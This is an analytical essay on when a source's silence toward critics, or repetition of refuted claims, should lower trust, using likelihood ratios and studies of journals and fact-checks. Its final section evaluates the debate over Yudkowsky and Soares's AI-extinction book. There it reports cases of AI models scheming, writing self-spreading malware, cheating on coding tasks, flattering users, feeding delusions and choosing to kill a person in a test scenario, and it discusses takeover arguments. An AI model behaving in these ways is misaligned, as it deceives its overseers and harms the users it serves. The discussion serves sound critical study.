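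In 2015 Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a way to identify harmful dissent without having to read anyone's mind. Dissent from a hypothesis impedes the growth of knowledge, they argued, if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The research avoids risks to producers at the public's expense. For example, it takes more care not to condemn a safe product than not to clear a dangerous one.
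4. The risks to producers and the risks to the public fall largely on different people.

Miller cites as a standard case the long campaign against the finding that smoking causes lung cancer. If the finding was right, rejecting it would lead to deaths. The contrarian research relied on dubious standards and protected tobacco companies' profits, while smokers and the people around them suffered most of the harm.

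Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that any such test works. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, they call it "both misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to public policy, and in a later book they examine the proposed criteria one by one. Bad faith is hard to establish because nobody has access to scientists' mental states. Longino's norm doesn't solve the problem either, because dissenters usually offer arguments, and outsiders struggle to tell a relevant reply from stubborn repetition.

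They argue against Biddle and Leuschner by pointing to people who deny that HIV causes AIDS and people who question the safety of childhood vaccines. Almost everyone would call this dissent harmful, but it fails the conditions about producers because it goes against the financial interests of drug companies. Miller notes that this doesn't strictly refute the proposal, because Biddle and Leuschner said only that dissent that meets all four conditions is harmful, and left room for other kinds of harmful dissent. But he agrees that a test that misses such clear cases isn't very useful.

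Miller's own test is whether the dissent came from a politically legitimate process, whether the risks of acting on it would fall fairly, and whether its standards of evidence are workable. Elliott thinks criteria like these can identify flagrant cases but leave people arguing about the difficult ones. His example is bisphenol A, a chemical that may or may not be harmful at the levels most people encounter. Some commentators see the chemical industry's influence behind the dissent, while others think the dissenters deserve a hearing.

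Nash replies, in *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science*, that leaving dissent alone can be dangerous too, and that targeting it is sometimes the best option available. That seems right for tobacco, where delay led to deaths. But de Melo-Martín and Intemann make the stronger case on whether a novice should accept a source's word that her critics are insincere. The source is badly placed to judge their sincerity, and it would suit her if they were insincere.

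Even a novice who could detect bad faith perfectly wouldn't know from that whether the critic was wrong. Most of Biddle and Leuschner's conditions concern who suffers if the dissent is mistaken, and only the condition about standards concerns the quality of the research. It seems reasonable for a source to stop corresponding with a critic who has misled her before. But if people she has no reason to distrust raise the same objection, the first critic's motives no longer excuse her from answering it.

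### Knowing that an argument is misleading

Fantl defends a more radical excuse. He thinks that a person may sometimes dismiss an argument without being able to say what's wrong with it. Consider this proof that 1 equals 0:

- Let x = 1. Then x² = x.
- Subtract 1 from both sides: x² − 1 = x − 1.
- Divide both sides by x − 1: x + 1 = 1.
- So x = 0. But x = 1, so 1 = 0.

The mistake is in the third line, which divides by x − 1 even though x − 1 is zero. Someone who has forgotten that you can't divide by zero may find every step convincing. But they still know that 1 isn't 0, so they know the proof contains a mistake somewhere, and it would be silly for them to become less sure that 1 isn't 0.

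Few people would disagree so far, but Fantl extends the point to controversial subjects such as vaccines, global warming and who shot John F. Kennedy. His argument has three steps. First, you can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even when you can't find the flaw in an argument against it. Second, if something you know gives you a decisive reason to act, you should act on it. If you know that a glass contains petrol, for instance, you shouldn't drink from it. Third, if an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to let it change your confidence. So if you know that a claim is true, you may be entitled to disregard the arguments against it. Philosophers had treated this conclusion as a paradox about dogmatism, but Fantl accepts it.

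In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl thinks it is in some ways easier for amateurs to keep their knowledge. His example is someone who knows no Bayesian statistics and meets a Bayesian argument that seems flawless. A bad argument of that kind could easily fool them, so the fact that this one seems flawless is only weak evidence that it is sound. Fantl says the same about people who reject psychic powers and then read meta-analyses that seem to show such powers exist. In *Let Me Think About It More*, Ballantyne questions whether being an amateur helps in this way.

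If Fantl is right about amateurs, his argument gives experts only a weak excuse to leave a critic unanswered. A specialist has the training to find flaws in arguments within her field, so if she studies one carefully and can't find a flaw, she has more reason than an amateur to suspect there isn't one.

Fantl grants that his advice is complete only if you can work out whether you know the claim in question. A novice has the further problem of working out whether the source knows it. The source may think that she does, but so does every dogmatist, and the novice can't directly check whether either of them is right. Even if Fantl has shown that the source may keep her belief, he hasn't given anyone else a reason to take her word for it.

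A source who hasn't found the mistake in a critic's argument can still reply by explaining why she thinks the argument must be wrong, as Bob could by citing his test of the 600-digit number. If she also admits that she hasn't found the mistake, her reply is unusually candid, and a novice might reasonably trust her more for it.

### Silence and persistence

These excuses can justify only a failure to reply. Dialogic irrationality also requires the source to keep making the claim, and repeating it needs its own justification. A researcher with no time to answer a serious objection still has time to add "some specialists dispute this". If she leaves that out, she is asking the public to trust her claim while withholding something they would want to know.

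A source doesn't have to give up a claim, or stop working on it, as soon as someone finds evidence against it. As Miller recounts, Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists need a shared framework partly to shield them from constant attacks on their basic assumptions, while Karl Popper thought that science becomes dogmatic without such attacks. Miller thinks science needs both the protection and the attacks.

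In essays from the early 1970s, the philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to say when it is reasonable to keep a theory despite unresolved problems. He described science as a competition between research programmes. Each has a "hard core" of basic assumptions, which its supporters agree not to give up, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which they change when observations don't fit. Every programme has known anomalies, observations it can't yet explain. If scientists abandoned a programme at the first anomaly, none would last long enough for them to find out what it could explain.

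Newton's theory of gravity had two famous anomalies of this kind. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated for it. They kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier worked out where that planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. Mercury's orbit was also turning slightly faster than the calculations allowed, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, near the Sun. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity.

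Astronomers responded in the same way both times, and both responses were reasonable, although the one for Mercury failed. Lakatos judges such changes by whether they lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be right. He calls a programme "progressive" if they do, and "degenerating" if its supporters only adjust it to fit each failure.

Lakatos thought that scientists could rationally stick with a degenerating programme, because it might recover, but he insisted that they must not deny its poor record. Astronomers met this condition with Mercury's orbit. Le Verrier had published the discrepancy himself, and anyone who kept using Newton's theory could read about it. To meet the condition today, a source would have to acknowledge the anomaly, say that she can't yet explain it, and give her reasons for carrying on anyway. She shouldn't tell the public that her theory fits all the evidence.

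Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, complained that this sets no time limit. He asked why, if it is rational to wait ten years for a programme to recover, it isn't rational to wait 11. Lakatos had no good answer, so a novice can't use his account to judge when a source has persisted too long. But a novice can often check whether a source meets the condition about the record, by comparing what she tells journalists with what she and her colleagues admit in technical papers.

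Some claims don't qualify for this kind of patience. The denialist's claim about transitional fossils, for example, has no record of successful predictions, whereas Newton's theory had made many, which gave astronomers reason to expect that they could explain the exceptions.

### Questions to ask about a silence

**Does the source have a public reason for not answering?** Some people have a stated policy, such as answering only criticism published in journals, or replying to their critics once a year. A policy that the source announced before the objection appeared is more believable than one she announced afterwards. She also has to follow the policy for it to explain her silence. If she says she never responds to blog posts but regularly mocks foolish ones, the policy doesn't explain why she ignored a good one.

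If there is a pointer to an earlier answer, the novice should follow it and compare the answer with the objection. A missing pointer doesn't prove evasion, since even conscientious experts leave some critics unanswered, but it does mean nobody has shown the novice an answer.

**Does lack of time excuse ignoring strong critics as well as weak ones?** In *Responding To Objections* (2006), Johnson observes that a stronger objection is a better test of an argument. The novice could therefore list which critics a source has answered and which she hasn't. If she has replied to a dozen confused letters but skipped the two objections that other specialists keep citing, lack of time can't be the explanation. Answering her two best critics is probably all that anyone could fairly ask of her, even if she ignores the letters.

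## How much silence and repetition should lower trust

Reliable people leave some critics unanswered too, whether from lack of time or for a better reason. A silence should therefore lower a novice's trust only so far as unreliable sources stay silent more often than reliable ones do. The likelihood ratio measures this:

LR = P(evidence | unreliable source) / P(evidence | reliable source)

The top line is the probability of seeing the evidence, such as an unanswered objection, if the source is unreliable, and the bottom line is the probability of seeing it if she is reliable. When the ratio is 1, the novice learns nothing from the evidence. "Unreliable" means that novices would do badly to take her word on the subject. Using only two categories keeps the arithmetic short, though real people are reliable to varying degrees.

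To use the ratio, the novice first converts his initial probability that the source is unreliable into odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. He then multiplies the odds by the ratio to get new odds. To convert these back to a probability, he uses the fact that odds of a to b equal a probability of a/(a + b).

Suppose that half of all reliable authors leave a serious criticism unanswered. Even if every unreliable author did so, silence would be only twice as likely from an unreliable author as from a reliable one. One silence could then raise a novice's confidence that an author is unreliable from 50% to at most 67%. If 70% of unreliable authors stay silent, which seems more realistic, the ratio is 1.4 and the novice's confidence rises from 50% to 58%.

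Repetition could count for much more. Suppose that after a prominent refutation, 5% of reliable sources and 50% of unreliable ones keep repeating the claim without responding. Unreliable sources are then 10 times as likely to do this, so seeing it would raise the probability that a source is unreliable from 50% to 91%.

These rates are illustrative, and so is the starting point of 50%, which is rather suspicious for a well-qualified researcher. The starting point makes a large difference:

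| Chance that the source is unreliable, at first | After evidence with a ratio of 2 | After evidence with a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 25% | 40% | 77% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% |

The result also depends heavily on how often reliable people keep repeating refuted claims. If 20% of them did so instead of 5%, the ratio would fall from 10 to 2.5, and 50% would rise only to 71%. So it is worth finding out how common silence and repetition are among ordinary researchers.

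### How often authors answer

The medical journal BMJ lets readers post criticism of its papers online, and its guidance, *Rapid responses*, tells authors that they have "an academic duty to respond to substantive criticism". Gøtzsche and colleagues looked at 350 research papers from 2005 to 2007 and found that 105 had drawn substantive criticism, meaning criticism that identified a problem that could invalidate the research or make it less reliable. Authors had responded in only 47 of those cases (45%). According to an editorial in the same journal, *Inadequate post-publication review of medical research*, the few earlier studies of the question had similar findings.

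Two editors also rated how severe each criticism was. The average was 2.2 both for the criticisms that authors answered and for those they ignored. If authors mostly stayed silent when a critic had found a real error, the ignored criticisms should have been rated more severe.

The 55% who stayed silent include both reliable and unreliable authors in unknown proportions, but a novice can work out a limit. Suppose that one author in ten was unreliable and that all of those stayed silent. Then about half of the reliable authors must also have stayed silent, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Unreliable authors would be twice as likely as reliable ones to stay silent. This ratio of 2 matches the first example and is the highest possible with that share of unreliable authors.

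Authors reply more often in some journals. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) examined a random sample of 2,066 articles published in 2018 by journals that accept critiques. Only 39 articles had linked critiques, 58 in total, and authors replied to 44 of them (76%). If reliable authors ignore the other 24%, the likelihood ratio for silence could be as high as about 4, which would raise a 50% probability that an author is unreliable to 81%. Silence in these journals may therefore mean more than silence on a comments page, perhaps because editors often invite authors to answer a critique before publishing it.

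But editors had already accepted these 58 critiques. Of the 330 leading journals that Hardwicke and colleagues examined, 37% didn't accept critiques. The *New England Journal of Medicine* limited letters to 175 words and required them within three weeks of publication. If a journal rejects a critic's letter, its readers don't learn that there was an objection for the author to answer. Readers of the critic's blog do see the objection, but the author may never have received it.

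Replying isn't strong evidence of reliability either. For *COMPare* (2019), researchers wrote to medical journals about 58 clinical trials whose authors had misreported the outcomes they had planned to measure. Where journals published the letters, the trial authors replied at length, but many made inaccurate statements, attacked the critics personally or changed the subject. In 41 of the 44 replies that Hardwicke and colleagues found, authors asserted that their original conclusions were unchanged. Some of them were surely right, but a novice learns little when an author stands by a paper, because nearly all authors who reply do the same. The other three replies are more informative because such replies are rare.

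People who have read a reply still disagree about whether it answers the criticism. Gøtzsche and colleagues asked the editors and the critics to judge this, and the critics were much harsher. A novice who takes a critic's word that "they never answered" will overestimate how often authors fail to answer.

### How long refuted claims last

Researchers have mostly studied the persistence of refuted claims by counting citations. Banobi, Branch and Hilborn (2011) examined seven prominent fisheries papers that other scientists had rebutted in print. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011), other papers had cited the originals 2,982 times and their 24 rebuttals 323 times. Per article, the originals got 17 times as many citations a year. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is something fishy going on* (2011) calls the study interesting but small, and adds that all seven papers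 appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, where almost anything gets more attention than a rebuttal.

A citation count doesn't show whether the people citing a claim believed it, so Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007) read the citing papers for *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*. They began with two 1993 studies that followed large groups of people and found that those who took vitamin E had about 40% less risk of heart attacks and similar events. In 2000 a large randomized trial called HOPE found no benefit, and several other trials had the same result.

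In 1997, 77% of the papers that cited the 1993 studies were favourable to vitamin E. The share fell to 57% in 2001 and 50% in 2005, while the share of unfavourable papers rose from 2% to 34%. So opinion did move, but five years after the trial half of these papers still supported the claim. (Papers that cite the original studies are a friendly sample. Of 29 papers from 2005 that cited HOPE, six were favourable.)

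Of the 60 favourable papers from 2001 and 2005, 50 didn't cite the HOPE trial. Those that did discuss contrary trials gave a wide range of answers, such as that the trials used synthetic vitamin E, that patients hadn't taken it with fatty food, or that five years was too short. Tatsioni and colleagues say many of these answers may be valid, but they would also expect them from people defending a belief at all costs. Either way, the people who gave these answers addressed the objection, so the marker doesn't apply to them.

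The same researchers also studied the much older claim that beta-carotene prevents cancer. Large trials contradicted it between 1994 and 1996. Ten of the 16 relevant papers that cited the best-known review in 2006 were still favourable to the claim. One of the ten argued against the trials, and the other nine did not cite any of them.

Most of these cases probably aren't examples of the behaviour Anderson describes, though they look like it. Seven of the nine papers reported laboratory work on animals or human tissue, and their authors may have copied a standard reference into their introductions without knowing about the trials. Anderson's marker requires some sign that the source knew of the criticism, and a paper that cites only the original claim contains no such sign.

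Psychology offers larger samples because researchers have failed to replicate many well-known experiments in the field. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022) followed 98 articles from 2008 that other researchers tried to replicate in a project published in 2015. A failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Less than 3% of the papers that cited the originals also cited the replication. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, which examined 95 replications from the same project, also found little sign that citations changed in response.

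Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, used a bigger sample and did find a decline. They compared citations to 228 papers before and after a failed replication, and estimated that the failure was associated with an average drop of 14%, from about 24 citations a year to 21. The drop grew with time. It could have other causes, such as general criticism of older research methods. It could also understate the change in opinion, since some of the later citations are critical.

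A source can cite a refutation and still repeat the refuted claim. In *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, Letrud and Hernes (2019) read 613 articles that cited one of three papers exposing a scientific myth. They found that 468 affirmed the myth and only 40 opposed it. A novice who finds a critic cited in a footnote should therefore read the sentence it supports before counting the citation as a response.

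### The original authors

All these figures describe what other people went on saying, but the marker concerns the person who made the claim. The nearest measurement seems to be in *Revised*, a blog post by Arslan (2019) on how often psychologists cited their own studies from the same replication project. Arslan points out that other researchers may have missed a failed replication, but the original authors hardly could have. Yet authors whose studies had failed to replicate cited them about as often as authors whose studies had replicated.

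This is weak evidence, because Arslan counted citations without reading them, and an author can cite an old study to discuss its failure to replicate. A failed replication also isn't always a refutation, since the new experiment may have been faulty or too small. But the evidence suggests that it is normal for psychologists, many of whom are presumably reliable, to keep relying on a finding after a failed replication. If 40% of reliable authors and 60% of unreliable ones do this, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, which would raise a 50% probability that an author is unreliable to 60%.

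So a novice shouldn't use a ratio of 10 whenever someone keeps citing a challenged study. That ratio is more plausible when the refutation was clear and prominent, the source demonstrably knew about it, and she repeated the claim in full without mentioning it. Reliable people seem unlikely to do that often, but nobody appears to have measured this.

### Politicians after a fact-check

A fact-check names the speaker and the statement, which makes it easier to see what that person does next. *Results from a new fact-checking field experiment* (Nyhan, 2013) announced an early test that Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran on legislators in nine US states. They sent some legislators letters warning that fact-checkers were active in their state and that exposed lies could damage a career. Others got a letter that mentioned only a study of accuracy, or no letter. Pacific Standard's *Fact Checking Might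 Make Politicians More Honest* reports that the experiment included 1,169 legislators and that the warning may have cut dishonesty by half.

News outlets were less likely to question what legislators said if the legislators had received the warning letters. But Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) point out in *Fact-Checking Politicians* that the letters had no significant effect on whether fact-checkers questioned the legislators. The letters also came before any correction, so the experiment can't show what politicians do after one.

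Mattozzi and colleagues tested that with Pagella Politica, Italy's main fact-checking organization. They followed 55 members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, they randomly picked one politician who had said something incorrect the week before, and Pagella Politica published a fact-check and tagged the politician on Twitter. The ten politicians had been making an average of 0.67 incorrect statements a week. After the fact-check, they made about 0.38 fewer relative to the other politicians, and the effect lasted for up to eight weeks.

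Some of the drop could be chance, since someone picked after a bad week will often have a better one next. When the researchers compared the ten politicians only with others who had also just said something incorrect, the drop was smaller, at 0.27, but still significant. The ten made fewer statements overall, and a larger share of them were too vague to check, but they didn't make more correct statements.

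The experiment counted incorrect statements on any subject, so it doesn't show whether the politicians stopped repeating the claim that Pagella Politica had checked. Also, a politician who replaces a false number with a vague complaint no longer shows the marker but is no more trustworthy than before.

In *Combating Repeated Lies*, Larraz, Salaverría and Serrano-Puche (2024) looked for repeated claims in 1,204 political fact-checks that the Spanish organization Newtral published over five years. They found that 24.8% concerned a claim that appeared in at least one other fact-check. The original speaker repeated the claim in only 19.1% of cases, while in 57.6% the repeater belonged to the same party. A novice who records each speaker's claims separately, as Hamblin's commitment stores suggest, would not count most of these repetitions against the first speaker.

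The 19.1% figure is probably too low, because when a politician repeats a claim almost word for word, Newtral usually just posts a link to its earlier fact-check, and these posts aren't in the database. On the other hand, the researchers counted claims as the same if they made the same point with different numbers. For example, one politician said 100,000 companies had closed, and another said Spain had lost 207,000 in six months. Refuting one figure doesn't necessarily refute the other.

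They also describe a case that a novice could follow from start to finish. In June 2023 Newtral checked a claim by Alberto Núñez Feijóo, the leader of the Popular Party, that his party had always raised pensions in line with prices. In July he repeated it on television. When the interviewer told him it was incorrect, he insisted that it was "absolutely correct". The marker applies because he repeated the claim after a public correction and answered a second correction, made to his face, with only a denial. Later he posted that his party had never frozen pensions and had raised them every year. This is a weaker claim, since a rise can be smaller than inflation, though he introduced it with "I reiterate".

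When repetition is this common among politicians, it gives the novice little reason to trust one less than another. The novice should probably have started with less trust in all of them.

### The effect of having many critics

Anyone well known enough will have left somebody unanswered. Suppose a reliable source answers 90% of her critics, which is far better than the BMJ authors managed, and that she has 20 critics. If each reply is independent of the others, the chance that she leaves at least one critic unanswered is

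1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

A source with 100 critics will almost certainly have left at least one unanswered, so a novice who searches until he finds a silence learns almost nothing from it.

How much a silence should lower the novice's trust depends on how he found it. Suppose an unreliable source ignores half of her critics and a reliable one ignores 10%. If the novice picks one serious critic before looking for replies and finds that the source ignored that critic, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a 50% probability that the source is unreliable rises to 83%. If he instead searches all 20 critics for one she ignored, he will almost always find one if she is unreliable, and 88% of the time if she is reliable. The ratio is then about 1.14, and the probability rises only to 53%. In both cases he could truthfully report that the source had ignored a serious critic.

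A source's opponents often publish a list of the questions she has never answered and leave out the ones she has. The novice can correct for this by choosing the criticisms himself before he looks for replies, perhaps the three that other specialists cite most, and then counting how many she answered. If he must start from an opponent's list, he should at least find out how many critics she has had.

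One careless repetition of a refuted claim is also weaker evidence against a source who speaks often than against one who rarely speaks. If a source gives 100 interviews and has a 1% chance in each of slipping into old wording that she has since corrected elsewhere, the chance that she does it at least once is 63%.

### Counting one silence five times

Multiplying the ratios for five unanswered critics is correct only if the silences are independent of one another once we know whether the source is reliable, and silences by the same person rarely are. If each silence has a ratio of 2, multiplying gives 2⁵ = 32, which would raise the probability that the source is unreliable from 50% to 97%.

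For example, suppose that half of all reliable sources never reply to critics, perhaps because they think it is a waste of time, and the other half always reply. Unreliable sources never reply. The first silence then has a ratio of 2, because it rules out the reliable sources who always reply. The second silence has a ratio of 1, because all the remaining sources never reply. The probability therefore stays at 67%, however many more silences follow.

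Real people are less uniform, so a second silence should usually lower trust further. It should lower trust more when it needs a different explanation from the first. A researcher who ignores five blog posts may not read blogs, but that wouldn't explain why she also ignores a critique in the journal that published her paper. Critics aren't independent of each other either. Ten people making the same objection should count as one objection, though it becomes harder to believe that the source hasn't heard it.

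The same applies to repetitions. Twenty uses of a line from a standard speech may reflect one decision to include it. The Washington Post's threshold of 20 repetitions is a reasonable way to establish that a politician knows about the correction, but the twentieth repetition adds very little evidence to the first nineteen.

The novice also should not multiply the ratio for silence by the ratio for repetition. Dialogic irrationality includes failing to respond, so the ratio for repeating a claim without responding already accounts for the silence, and multiplying 10 by 2 would count it twice.

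### From the source to the claim

All these probabilities are about the source. To estimate how likely the claim is to be true, the novice also needs to know how often reliable and unreliable sources are right. Suppose, again for illustration, that claims of this sort are true 90% of the time when a reliable source makes them and 50% of the time when an unreliable one does.

If the novice thinks there is a 50% chance that the source is unreliable, the probability that her claim is true is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. If he then catches her in dialogic irrationality with a ratio of 10, the chance that she is unreliable rises to 91%, and the probability that the claim is true falls to 0.09 × 0.9 + 0.91 × 0.5 ≈ 0.54. Even if he became certain that she was unreliable, it would fall only to 0.50, where it would have been if she had never spoken. The probability should fall less if other experts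 support the claim on separate grounds.

A novice who has good reason to think a criticism is sound, say because the source's own allies accept it, has evidence against the claim or the argument for it. The source's failure to reply doesn't make that evidence any stronger. But silence from a whole field can bear fairly directly on the claim. If the field has known of an objection for years and has every reason to want it answered, but nobody has tried, the most likely explanation may be that nobody can. One person's silence supports that conclusion only slightly.

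Trust in a source and belief in her claim can move in opposite directions. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (2013) reports an experiment in which participants rated their belief in a finding that later evidence contradicted. Belief averaged 78.9 when the original authors hadn't acknowledged the contrary evidence and another journal had published it, but 41.6 when the original authors had acknowledged that evidence. Participants were right to doubt the finding more after its authors conceded a problem, and they would also have been right to trust those authors more. But an author who cares mainly about the finding loses by conceding, which may help explain why so few do.

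## The charge that those who warn of AI catastrophe do not answer their critics

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They argue that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) built with anything like today's methods would end up with strange goals nobody intended, and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

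The two men have made arguments like this for many years, and critics accuse them of carrying on regardless of what anyone says or what happens. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the harshest recent version of the charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work, and they begin by saying that their critics think the company's work will destroy the world. A novice can count this commercial interest against them, as with the engineer from the bottling company, but still has to look at their reasons.

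Three of their complaints matter here:

- Yudkowsky and Soares offer no real evidence.
- Their analogy between training an AI and biological evolution is weak.
- When new facts seem to go against them, they say that their theory was compatible with those facts all along.

None of these charges is quite the same as dialogic irrationality. The last is nearly the opposite, since it accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of always having an answer. Barnett and colleagues suspect that the two have either reinterpreted their old claims or made claims too vague to be proven wrong. To judge this charge, a novice has to read the old texts and compare them with what Yudkowsky and Soares now say they meant, because searching for a missing reply won't help.

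### The demand for evidence

In the chapter containing the book's main argument for expecting AIs to have the wrong goals, Barnett and colleagues found a dialogue of about 800 words between two fictional aliens, more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, and "effectively zero empirical research". They want a theory that predicts something about existing AIs, though they agree it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence.

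The book has a long online supplement, and one of its pages, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, does offer evidence. It lists six kinds of bad behaviour:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed, and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- Models from several companies chose to kill a person in an invented scenario.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks.
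- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began flattering its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots fed some users' delusions.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that this is what one would expect if AIs had "alien drives" that only mostly coincide with being helpful.

Barnett and colleagues quote the list and reply that these behaviours are rare, and that they are human rather than alien, since people also cheat, flatter and blackmail, and Hitler was a person. Each side has therefore answered the other at least once on this complaint, so a novice can go on to judge how good the replies are.

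Both sides agree that chatbots are usually helpful but disagree about what this shows. According to the supplement, an AI would act helpfully in ordinary use whether it truly wanted to help people or had odd drives that usually happened to line up with helping. If that's right, everyday helpfulness has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is almost no evidence of which sort of AI we have, and we can tell the two apart only by how they act in unusual situations.

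Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would make you suspect that a coworker who brings in cookies plans to poison the office. This is a good objection, but companies trained chatbots "over and over and over" to sound friendly, so a friendly chatbot is more like a coworker whose boss insists on cookies. Still, if friendliness is equally likely with or without alien drives (a likelihood ratio of 1), it doesn't support alien drives either. Yudkowsky and Soares need the unusual cases, or their theory, to support that claim.

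Their best unusual case is probably that ChatGPT has encouraged psychotic people's delusions, even though it will tell you that doing so is harmful. This is evidence that an AI can know what its makers want and do something else, whether or not its motive is human. Other examples on the same page are at least stranger than flattery. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them.

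These examples stop at 2025, and a novice looking up how models behaved in 2026 should distinguish the same two claims. A model that knowingly does what its makers don't want is evidence that training can fail, but it is evidence of alien drives only if its motive is one that people don't have.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Mechanize essay rejects the demand for evidence altogether, because some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable. A logical argument can be sound before anyone has data. Barnett and colleagues also seem wrong to say that the theory predicts that today's chatbots would plot to kill everyone, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction from an AI strong enough to cause it. But they have a point about novices, who can never use the theory's main prediction to check the people who made it if that prediction comes true only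 when it is too late.

The complaint is fair as a criticism of the chapter, but it is wrong about the authors because they offered evidence in the supplement. That evidence has drawn a reply, so the dispute counts as answered and contested.

### One chance to get it right

The book says humanity will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe. Engineers can test their methods on AIs too weak to kill everyone, but the methods then have to work the first time on an AI that can.

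Barnett and colleagues ask why the line between the two should be so sharp. They expect AIs to pass through many stages in between, and compare those AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. Engineers could find and fix problems at each stage, as they did with cars and planes.

Clara Collier raises a similar objection in *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine *Asterisk*. She worries about superintelligent AI herself, so a novice can't dismiss her criticism as hostility. She thinks the claim about one try depends on "fast takeoff", a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it. The book's introduction gives this idea two sentences, and she finds no real defence of it anywhere in the book. She says most other researchers who worry about AI expect slower progress. Even the scenario *AI 2027* has several AIs competing over a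 period of years.

Collier reports that Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review by saying that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, and she explains why she disagrees. Barnett and colleagues quote another answer from the supplement, which is that if you tried to enslave dragons, it wouldn't matter much whether they grew up quickly or slowly, because once mature they would roast you. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer.

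The dragon story is a fable, but it does respond to the critics. Its point is that slow progress doesn't remove the moment when people first depend on an AI that could overpower them. It doesn't explain why people would learn so little from the young dragons, which is what the critics were asking. In this dispute too, the critics have received an answer, but the matter is still contested. A novice who read only the book wouldn't find either answer, which is another reason to search beyond the text under attack.

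Collier's wider criticism is that the book's thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence", since its premise has changed but its conclusion has not. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write AIs by hand, and argued that an AI's values would change drastically as it rapidly improved itself. The book says that companies now grow AIs through training, without being able to write values into them, and that the AIs will therefore have alien values.

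That should make a novice a little suspicious, but it isn't an instance of the marker. Two separate arguments can support the same conclusion, and Collier notes that Soares was still defending the older one in 2022. She also credits Yudkowsky with admitting that he was wrong to doubt neural networks, the technology behind current AI.

She also complains about which critics the book answers. One chapter replies to five objections, such as that an AI might find humans useful, trade with them or keep them as pets. People had made all five by 2008. If she is right, the book answers critics but not the ones who learned most from the years since, so a novice who counts replies should also check how old the objections are.

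A review published by Lawfare is milder. It says the book's central thesis "remains unproven" because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI (to make its goals match what people want), whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. This undercuts the book's certainty but gives no reason to think its conclusion is false. The review also doesn't allege evasion, since it mentions the book's extensive online answers to objections.

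### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with evolution starts from the fact that natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and in that sense "trained" humans for a single goal. Humans, however, came to want sweet food, sex and friendship rather than the goal itself. These usually led to more children at the time, but humans still used contraception once they had invented it.

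Companies train AIs by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the millions or billions of numbers in a neural network so that its output scores better. An AI trained this way might come to want things that led to good scores during training, and might pursue them in ways its makers would hate once it had more options.

Soares and others also use evolution to suggest that an AI's abilities might grow very quickly while the methods for keeping it safe stop working. They call this the "sharp left turn". They compare it to the rapid growth of human abilities within a few thousand generations, which was far faster than evolution was changing human bodies.

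Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to both uses. On speed, he compares how fast brains learn with how fast evolution does. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the number of updates per generation is

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion,

while evolution makes one small change to the genome. In most animals, death then wipes out everything the brain has learned. Humans found a way round this by teaching their children. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learned survived in its culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

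On Pope's account, the explosion in human abilities happened because evolution had been wasting nearly all of what individuals learned. AI companies don't train billions of small learners and then delete them, so they have no such waste to recover. He accepts that AI progress could still speed up suddenly, for instance if AIs took over AI research, but thinks people should judge that possibility from evidence about AI.

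Pope's objection about values is that people born today grow up and learn in the modern world, whereas the analogy treats them as if evolution had trained them in one environment and then moved them to another. He says this makes modern humans a fresh training run in new conditions, which doesn't show what a finished AI will do when its conditions change.

He concludes that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI, even as an illustration. He gives the example of a car company whose cars explode because its owners, "insane space clowns", fit them with landmines instead of hubcaps. He says other car makers have nothing to learn from it.

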